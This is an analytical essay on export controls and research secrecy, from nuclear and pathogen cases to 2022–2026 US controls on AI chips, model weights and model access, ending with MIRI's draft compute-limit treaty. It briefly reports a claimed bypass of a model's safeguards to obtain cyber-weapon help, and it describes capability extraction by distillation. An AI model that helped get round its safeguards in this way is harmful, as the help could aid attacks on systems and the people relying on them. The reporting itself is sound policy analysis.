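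Under the deemed-export rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen counts as exporting it to the country they are a citizen of, even if the conversation takes place on American soil. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office. Whether such a release needs a licence depends on the country and the item. The Commerce Department requires no licence to release some biological technology to nationals of Canada and other Australia Group members.

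The exemptions for published information and fundamental research matter more to scientists than the controls do. Information is "published" if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, as with journal articles, library books and open conferences. "Fundamental research" is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as long as the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A university can therefore lose the exemption if it lets a sponsor veto publication.

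Suppose a doctoral student from China works in an American laboratory on an openly published project. The laboratory can share the results with her without a licence. If it also has a manufacturer's confidential manual for building a controlled instrument, showing her the manual may require a licence, because the manual is not part of the open research.

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, ignored this distinction. He worked on an Air Force drone project whose contract restricted foreign access to the data, and he let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, see some of it. The students could have worked freely on most of the university's other research. A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence.

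### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

The fundamental-research exemption came out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring Western technology through universities. In August 1982 researchers withdrew about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department warned that presenting them might break export law. A National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Dale Corson concluded that year that open university research accounted for only a small part of the Soviet gains. The panel also thought the United States was more likely to stay ahead by doing research quickly than by hiding it.

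President Reagan largely accepted this argument in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985. The directive states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control over federally funded research, the funding agency must classify it, preferably before the work begins. Otherwise the agency may not restrict how scientists conduct or report the research, unless a statute allows it.

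The directive gave researchers a clear rule, and later administrations reaffirmed it. But it is executive policy, so a president could withdraw it. It also provides few options between full openness and classification, which is awkward when a university laboratory without cleared staff produces an unexpectedly dangerous result.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known dispute over publication began when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and drew on public sources, factory visits and interviews. He hoped to show that secrecy was stifling debate on nuclear policy. The Energy Department said about a fifth of the text was Restricted Data, and the government sued.

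On 9 March 1979 the federal judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order barring *The Progressive*, its employees and its agents from publishing or communicating any Restricted Data in the article (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). They could still print the rest. On 26 March he replaced the order with a preliminary injunction meant to last until a full trial.

The government needed to show only that the information met the statutory definition and that the magazine was publishing it with the knowledge the act required, as Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’*, a legal column written while the case was pending. It did not have to show that anyone had leaked a document. Warren also had to reconcile the injunction with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision to let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He thought the bomb article was different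 because it was technical rather than historical, and because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allows injunctions.

The experts disagreed about how much help the article would give. In affidavits excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one witness swore that it would save a country seeking a hydrogen bomb substantial time and resources, while another swore that it contained nothing beyond what followed from well-known physics. Warren doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide but thought that it might speed up a national programme. In a passage reprinted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, he acknowledged that to his knowledge no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

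In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction after learning that reports with similar information had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. He refused. They appealed, but in September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article that autumn.

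The case therefore settled very little. Warren had granted only a preliminary injunction, and his reasoning does not bind other courts. The appeals court dismissed the appeal as moot, and no court has since decided whether the government can constitutionally treat a private person's ideas as born secret. The MTSU encyclopedia of the First Amendment lists the case among the few in American history in which a court blocked publication of a story. The injunction kept the article out of print for about six months, and the publicity drew far more attention to the subject than a small magazine could have.

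### How a private enrichment method became secret

The government had more success with SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, because the owners cooperated. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing the method since 1992. In 1996 USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. The American and Australian governments signed an agreement in 2000 that let companies in both countries work on it together, according to a timeline from Global Laser Enrichment, the firm later formed to commercialise the method.

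In June 2001 the Energy Department announced in the Federal Register (2001) that the Secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process as Restricted Data. The notice did not identify them. Officials told Secrecy News that they worried the process could be used for weapons, and that the owners would not contest the decision. The owners had good reason to accept it, because they needed government approval to build a plant and secrecy also kept the details from competitors.

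Global Laser Enrichment calls SILEX the only privately owned technology classified under US law, but Secrecy News reported in a correction that the head of the Energy Department's classification office knew of at least one other laser enrichment case. A former head of the office recalled that officials also classified some of the laser fusion work of a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told anyone who demonstrated a new method of separating isotopes to report it for classification advice.

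In all these cases, officials could find and talk to the companies or researchers involved before the details were public. SILEX also had a single owner with a commercial reason to keep it secret. Morland wanted to publish, and the government learned that others could work out the same details.

### An export licence for a virology paper

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, produced altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Both teams had American funding and wanted to learn whether the virus could become a pandemic threat in nature. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

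In December 2011, a US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not compel them, and the research was unclassified. After seeing revised manuscripts, the board withdrew the request in March 2012, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

The Dutch government had a stronger tool in export controls. It told Fouchier that sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, was an export of technology under the European Union's dual-use regulation. He needed a licence because H5N1 was a listed pathogen. Fouchier objected that the regulation exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. He first threatened to publish without permission, but applied under protest in April 2012. The government granted the licence within days, and the paper appeared in June.

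Erasmus then went to court to establish that it had not needed a licence. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation was meant to prevent the spread of weapons, and held that the paper went beyond methods already in the public domain. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, holding that Erasmus had no remaining interest to defend because it had received the licence. The appeals court did not decide whether a scientist needs a licence to submit such a paper.

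An official licensing a machine can choose who receives it, but a licence to send a paper to a journal in effect releases its contents to everyone, so the official can only allow or prevent publication. The Dutch government allowed publication. If it had refused, it would have had to explain why an export official should overrule the scientists and public health experts who by then mostly favoured publication.

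### Intrusion software and safety testing

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, another supplier group, agreed to control tools for "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. They were responding to reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The new entries covered systems for creating, delivering or operating such software, and the technology for developing it.

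The wording on technology covered much of the work done in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could use it, then sends the program and an explanation to the company that can fix the flaw. If the company's engineers were abroad, that message could be a controlled export. An urgent exchange between security teams in several countries during an attack could be one too.

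When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of uncertainty about the law. The department shelved its proposal, and the United States included security researchers in the negotiations to revise the international text. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the entry on operating intrusion software to products that command and control it. The US rule did not take effect until 2022.

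The standard exemption for published information had been little help to security researchers. They usually report a flaw to the manufacturer and wait for a repair before publishing, so that criminals cannot use the flaw in the meantime. Under the original wording, publishing the flaw could be exempt while reporting it privately needed a licence.

Companies that test AI models for dangerous biological knowledge have a similar problem. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the test questions and results may contain controlled information, and that many of the best testers are Canadian, British or European. Confidential results generally do not qualify as published. A licence can take a month or more, but the companies want to finish testing in weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation for such tests.

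Bloomfield and colleagues propose official guidance and narrow exceptions for approved testers. They want to keep the controls because a company may be responsible if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users, which gives the company a reason to test. This seems right, and the 2017 amendment is a useful precedent because it protected private disclosure for defensive purposes while keeping spyware makers under control.

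### How much time secrecy buys

Secrecy can delay a weapons programme only if its scientists need the secret information and cannot easily work it out themselves. Physicists debated secrecy before there was any law on the subject. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for reactors. German physicists reached the opposite conclusion and continued to depend on heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much withholding the measurement slowed the German programme, which had other problems, but it is one of the better examples of an unpublished result that may have delayed a weapons programme.

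Stopping publication also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

Tacit knowledge is a better-documented obstacle. It consists of skills and judgement that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) and compared how long different countries took to build a first bomb. Later programmes were seldom faster than the American one, even though their scientists knew that a bomb was possible and some had detailed information about it. Soviet spies obtained a description of the American plutonium bomb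 in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947 and needed more than five years to do it, although it had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war.

These times are only rough evidence about skill, because each country also had to build reactors and plants to make the material. Biological weapons are a better test because the equipment is cheaper. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had ample money, trained scientists and access to the published literature. In the early 1990s it tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, but its attacks with them killed nobody. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even the Soviet programme had trouble moving production from one site to another, despite written procedures and help from experienced staff.

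Aum did succeed with sarin, which it made from published chemistry and used to kill more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier in some fields than in others, and the barrier may weaken over time. By August 2025, four leading AI companies had disclosed that their models frequently exceeded human experts in biology, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. A model that can help someone work out why an experiment failed could supply some of the knowledge that published papers leave out.

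The evidence on tacit knowledge mainly supports controls on people and training, although it is often used to defend secrecy. If a paper is not enough to make a weapon, suppressing it prevents less harm than officials expect. Expert help is more valuable to a weapons program. Pakistan had it from Abdul Qadeer Khan, while Libya lacked it and could not use what it had bought. Western governments acted on this after the Soviet collapse by helping to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research, to give them less reason to sell their skills.

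Basic designs have been much harder to keep secret. Between 1964 and 1967, at the Livermore laboratory's request, a few young physicists with no weapons experience used only public sources to design a nuclear bomb that the laboratory's experts thought credible. This suggested that competent physicists elsewhere could do the same, although the design did not give them the nuclear material or a working weapon.

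Secrecy also creates problems for the country that keeps it. The physicist Richard Feynman later recounted that workers at the wartime uranium plants in Oak Ridge did not know what they were handling and stored some of it in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction. Dividing up information to protect it from spies also prevents colleagues from spotting one another's mistakes. On balance, secrecy about production details has probably gained months or years when only a few people knew them, and very little once the underlying science was public.

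### Where the boundary falls

In most of these cases, governments controlled private know-how tied to a listed item and did not restrict open science. Even Restricted Data, which covers a whole subject, excludes basic physics and general descriptions of how nuclear plants work. The main exception is the Dutch licence requirement, which the Dutch government did not use to stop the paper.

The line is drawn there for practical reasons. A company with a secret process has a limited number of employees and customers, and it usually has its own reasons to guard the secret. A scientific field has thousands of members in many countries, any of whom may make the same discovery. In the United States, the constitutional protection of speech also makes a publication ban risky for the government to defend in court, as *The Progressive* case and the Bernstein encryption case showed.

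The boundary between controlled and uncontrolled information depends on how openly people share it, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a researcher may generally publish a finding even if she would need a licence to share it confidentially with one foreign colleague. A government that wants to keep dangerous results out of journals therefore has to act earlier, by deciding which experiments to fund.

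### US policy on pathogen research in 2026

The United States took that approach to pathogens in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work likely to make a biological agent more harmful in ways that could have serious consequences for society. Projects that only might have such results need a favourable recommendation from a new independent review body.

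The policy replaces rules issued in 2024 and moves from lists of agents to a judgement about risk. It can cover any microorganism or toxin if the experiment could, for example, make it spread more easily or resist treatment. Purely computational research is banned only if it involves a foreign country or organisation that the government considers a concern. The Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments had American funding but would probably not qualify for it now.

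Its provisions on journals are voluntary. Editors "could consider" stricter review of potentially dangerous research, and if a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions in the cover letter. Nobody has to submit a manuscript to the government for approval. But a project that passes the independent review must follow a risk plan, which may limit how the scientists share information and require them to alert publishers before submitting a paper. These limits become conditions of the grant. An institution that breaks the policy can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

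The definition of serious consequences also includes an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from knowledge itself. Reviewers could therefore reject an experiment partly because of what readers would learn from its results, even if the laboratory were perfectly safe.

According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM, the American microbiologists' society, objected that the broad categories would impede the country's response to future outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for investing in safer facilities and training instead. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who want tighter rules feared the vague wording would add to the confusion. That criticism is fair, because researchers must certify in writing, under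 threat of penalties, whether their work falls within the rule.

Funding agencies were due to issue guidance to institutions by 17 November 2026, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. President Trump's May 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place. The ban does not cover laboratories that take no federal money, although the government has asked a working group to look at regulating them too.

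## US export controls on AI, from chips to access to models

The United States has no ban on developing advanced AI, but between 2022 and 2026 it extended its export controls from AI chips to chipmaking machines, fast memory, model weights and remote access. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rules and often widened them after companies found lawful workarounds.

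| Date | What BIS added | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Chip speed and link speed; how advanced the factory is |
| October 2023 | Chips with slower links; buyers with a Chinese parent company | Chip speed and density; location of headquarters |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment | Memory speed for its size; use of American technology |
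| January 2025 | Chips for most of the world; weights of closed models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| June 2026 | Any foreign person's access to two Anthropic models | A letter naming the models |
| November 2026 | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely | Total computing power provided |

### Chips and the machines that make them

Under the rules of 7 October 2022, exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. BIS scored arithmetic by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processed. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. It also met the threshold for data exchange, 600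 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the restricted chip but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on link speed and relied on the arithmetic score, now called total processing performance (TPP). It also set lower TPP limits for chips with high performance for their area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored under the new limits but had fast memory, making it useful for running finished models.

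The 2023 revision also required a licence to supply restricted chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this requirement survived later policy changes. A Chinese company could not import the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

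Blocking chip exports would achieve little if China could make equally good chips, so the 2022 rules also covered equipment for advanced chip factories and limited the help Americans could give those factories. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of this equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended American licensing to more equipment made abroad with American technology. The bureau also began controlling high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips.

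### The diffusion rule and model weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the administration wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving trusted buyers access to American models and chips. The rule would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and caps on sales to most other countries.

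It also put model weights on the control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training at that scale would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about ten months at 40% of their peak speed. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a foreign company that obtained the weights could avoid most of the effect of the chip controls.

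The rule exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for leaving most open development outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one. The threshold would therefore have risen automatically whenever a developer released a stronger open model, whereas officials had to revise the threshold for computers themselves in the 1990s.

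Most of the new requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Legally, the announcement was only a promise not to enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove most of it, including the entry for weights, until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

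### Chip sales to China

US policy on selling chips to China changed several times. The Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow sales in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. Officials would review licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. The Federal Register notice capped shipments of a product to China at half the amount sold for use in the United States and required buyers to screen remote users.

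A scandal brought pressure to tighten the rules again. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

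On 16 November BIS released a rule on such rentals. Exporters need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This threshold equals about 760 H100s, far more than the 16-chip limit in one proposed AI treaty but far fewer than the largest models need. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between buildings.

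The control applies to the sale of the chips, and BIS did not have to define renting computing power as an export. It resembles the Australia Group's catch-all rules, except that it concerns a civilian service. Because it saw a risk of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS also required licences to send advanced chips there, though it exempted many American-owned buyers.

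Congress may turn parts of this policy into statute. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the proposals:

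- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also addresses remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls.

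House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three, but Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December. A fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House. It would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

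### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 10 June 2026 for mandatory outside testing of AI models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Two days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

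Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. A customer later claimed in a lawsuit that the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get help with a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official told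 Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In a statement summarised by MLex (2026), Anthropic said that it would restore access to Fable 5 gradually and that Mythos 5 was cleared only for US organisations. It said it would work with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to a wider group of domestic and foreign partners.

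The shutdown also affected people who used the models to find and fix security flaws. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks had hurt defenders. A less drastic order could have named the dangerous capability and given Anthropic time to block it. The model would have stayed available in the meantime, which carried some risk if Sacks was right about the danger.

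A separate executive order in June led to a federal framework for handling advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published it as of October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a version of the catch-all control in which officials tell a particular company that it now needs a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used such letters to stop chip sales to China. A letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a regulation.

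Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal basis for the June order. The Commerce Department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the order to nearly all foreigners. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. It also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

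Even if those provisions apply, the government must show that giving someone access to a model exports something. For foreigners inside the United States, the deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and users receive its answers without seeing the weights, architecture or code. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

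The rules on ordinary software support the same conclusion. A computer converts source code into object code, the form it can run. Giving a foreign person in the United States source code can be a deemed export, but giving them object code cannot. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but sharing the object code still does not count as a release. A chatbot user receives even less, because the program never leaves the company's servers.

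The government would probably reply that access to a model allows distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A rival laboratory could send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. The laboratory would not obtain the original weights, but its model might acquire many of the same abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting capabilities this way, which makes it harder for the company to dismiss the risk.

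Distillation is a good reason to limit bulk use by suspected rivals, but not to call every answer an export, because the same argument would apply to any hosted model that a competitor might learn from. Distillation also doesn't match the government's stated reason for acting in June, which was that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to get help with hacking.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that particular answers could themselves be controlled technology. Detailed instructions for certain hacking tools might qualify. This theory avoids the question of release, because the user receives the answer. But in its letter, the Commerce Department restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. To justify stopping all use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

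Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it novel and uncertain. The essay's view is stronger under the existing rules, because the House would have had little reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act if remote use of controlled technology were already an export.

No court appears to have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 in its product, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide, and no ruling in the case seems to have appeared by early December.

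Two courts have ruled on the Pentagon's decision to treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, though neither ruling concerned export controls on access to a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided federal appeals panel in Washington found the Pentagon justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models.

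### Published weights

Model weights that a developer posts for anyone to download fall outside the export rules, which exempt published information. The developer cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the June order could not have disabled the downloaded copies.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. Before publication, officials could restrict transfers of the weights or require safety tests. After publication, they can control chips and computing services, but this mainly limits training and large-scale use. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it could just about run on a single server with eight H200 chips, which has 1,128 gigabytes of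 memory. The server's TPP would be about 1% of the threshold in the November rule on data centres.

Governments can also pressure companies that host open models for customers. Some US officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Lawfare reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. American hosts are easy to find and regulate, but restricting them would not stop people from running downloaded copies on their own machines.

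A ban on publishing weights would also raise the question of whether weights are speech. In the Bernstein case, judges treated source code as speech partly because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Weights are harder to defend that way, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. But researchers study and exchange them, and a law against posting them would restrict the spread of information before anyone had misused it.

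No court has decided how the First Amendment applies to publishing model weights. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the government may regulate what code does. A court could treat weights similarly. The government would then have more freedom to restrict publication than it had with a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but it would still have to justify the restriction and keep it reasonably narrow.

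Legion made a different argument, that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". Congress has barred the president from restricting these under the emergency law used for most economic sanctions. The June order relied mainly on export-control law, which has no such limit, so the argument may not help much even if a court accepts the label.

### Rivalry, cybersecurity and safety

The chip rules mainly serve the US in its rivalry with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the chips in its November rule as "super intelligence" technology, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also promises to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology. None of the rules limits how large a model an American company may train at home, so they are poor evidence of whether a government would restrain its own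 developers, as a ban would require.

Because the rules serve rivalry, officials also adjust them for trade and diplomacy. In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The revenue-sharing deals on chips are even further from the logic of a ban, because receiving a quarter of the sale price would not make it acceptable to sell a chip that officials thought would help someone build a catastrophically dangerous system.

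The June order was closer to a safety measure. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials may have restricted foreigners only because export control was the one legal tool immediately available. But their stated concern was hacking, and they acted after Anthropic had trained and released the models. The order shows that a government can stop the use of a hosted model within hours, but not that it could detect or prevent the training of a new one.

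US export controls are evidence of how companies would respond to limits on AI inputs. After the US restricted exports of fast chips to China, Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with the limits, and Chinese companies rented computing power abroad. Developers under an AI ban would have similar reasons to look for substitutes, whatever the government's motive for the ban.

A treaty would also need the cooperation of China, which these controls are meant to hold back. Beijing has denounced the proposed chip laws as a threat to global supply chains. After four years of restrictions aimed at its industry, it may suspect that an American proposal for worldwide chip limits is another attempt to preserve the US lead.

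## Chips and chip factories in a proposed AI ban

Unlike the US export controls, a ban would have to bind every developer, including those in the countries that make the chips. The fullest published draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a fifteen-article treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

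### How a training limit becomes a hardware limit

The central article prohibits artificial superintelligence, which the drafters define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, the drafters limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
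| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The MIRI draft treats anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their real purpose. The treaty's technical body can approve exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, treats quantity only as evidence of purpose. A numerical limit is easier to enforce than a judgement about intent, but it will sometimes stop harmless work.

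The treaty's limit is low enough that it would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The Biden administration's diffusion rule controlled model weights only from 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit. The drafters chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. They compare the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other powers scrap warships they already had.

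### The 16-chip rule

An inspector outside a data centre cannot see how many operations its computers perform. Inspectors can count chips, however, and the size of a training run depends on how many chips the developer has and how long they run:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the drafters assume that a developer achieves half that rate. Under that assumption, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

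Article V therefore requires members to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a facility that they have declared to the technical body and opened to monitoring. The drafters' appendix gives the times for other cluster sizes and a target date for finding and registering clusters.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
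| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

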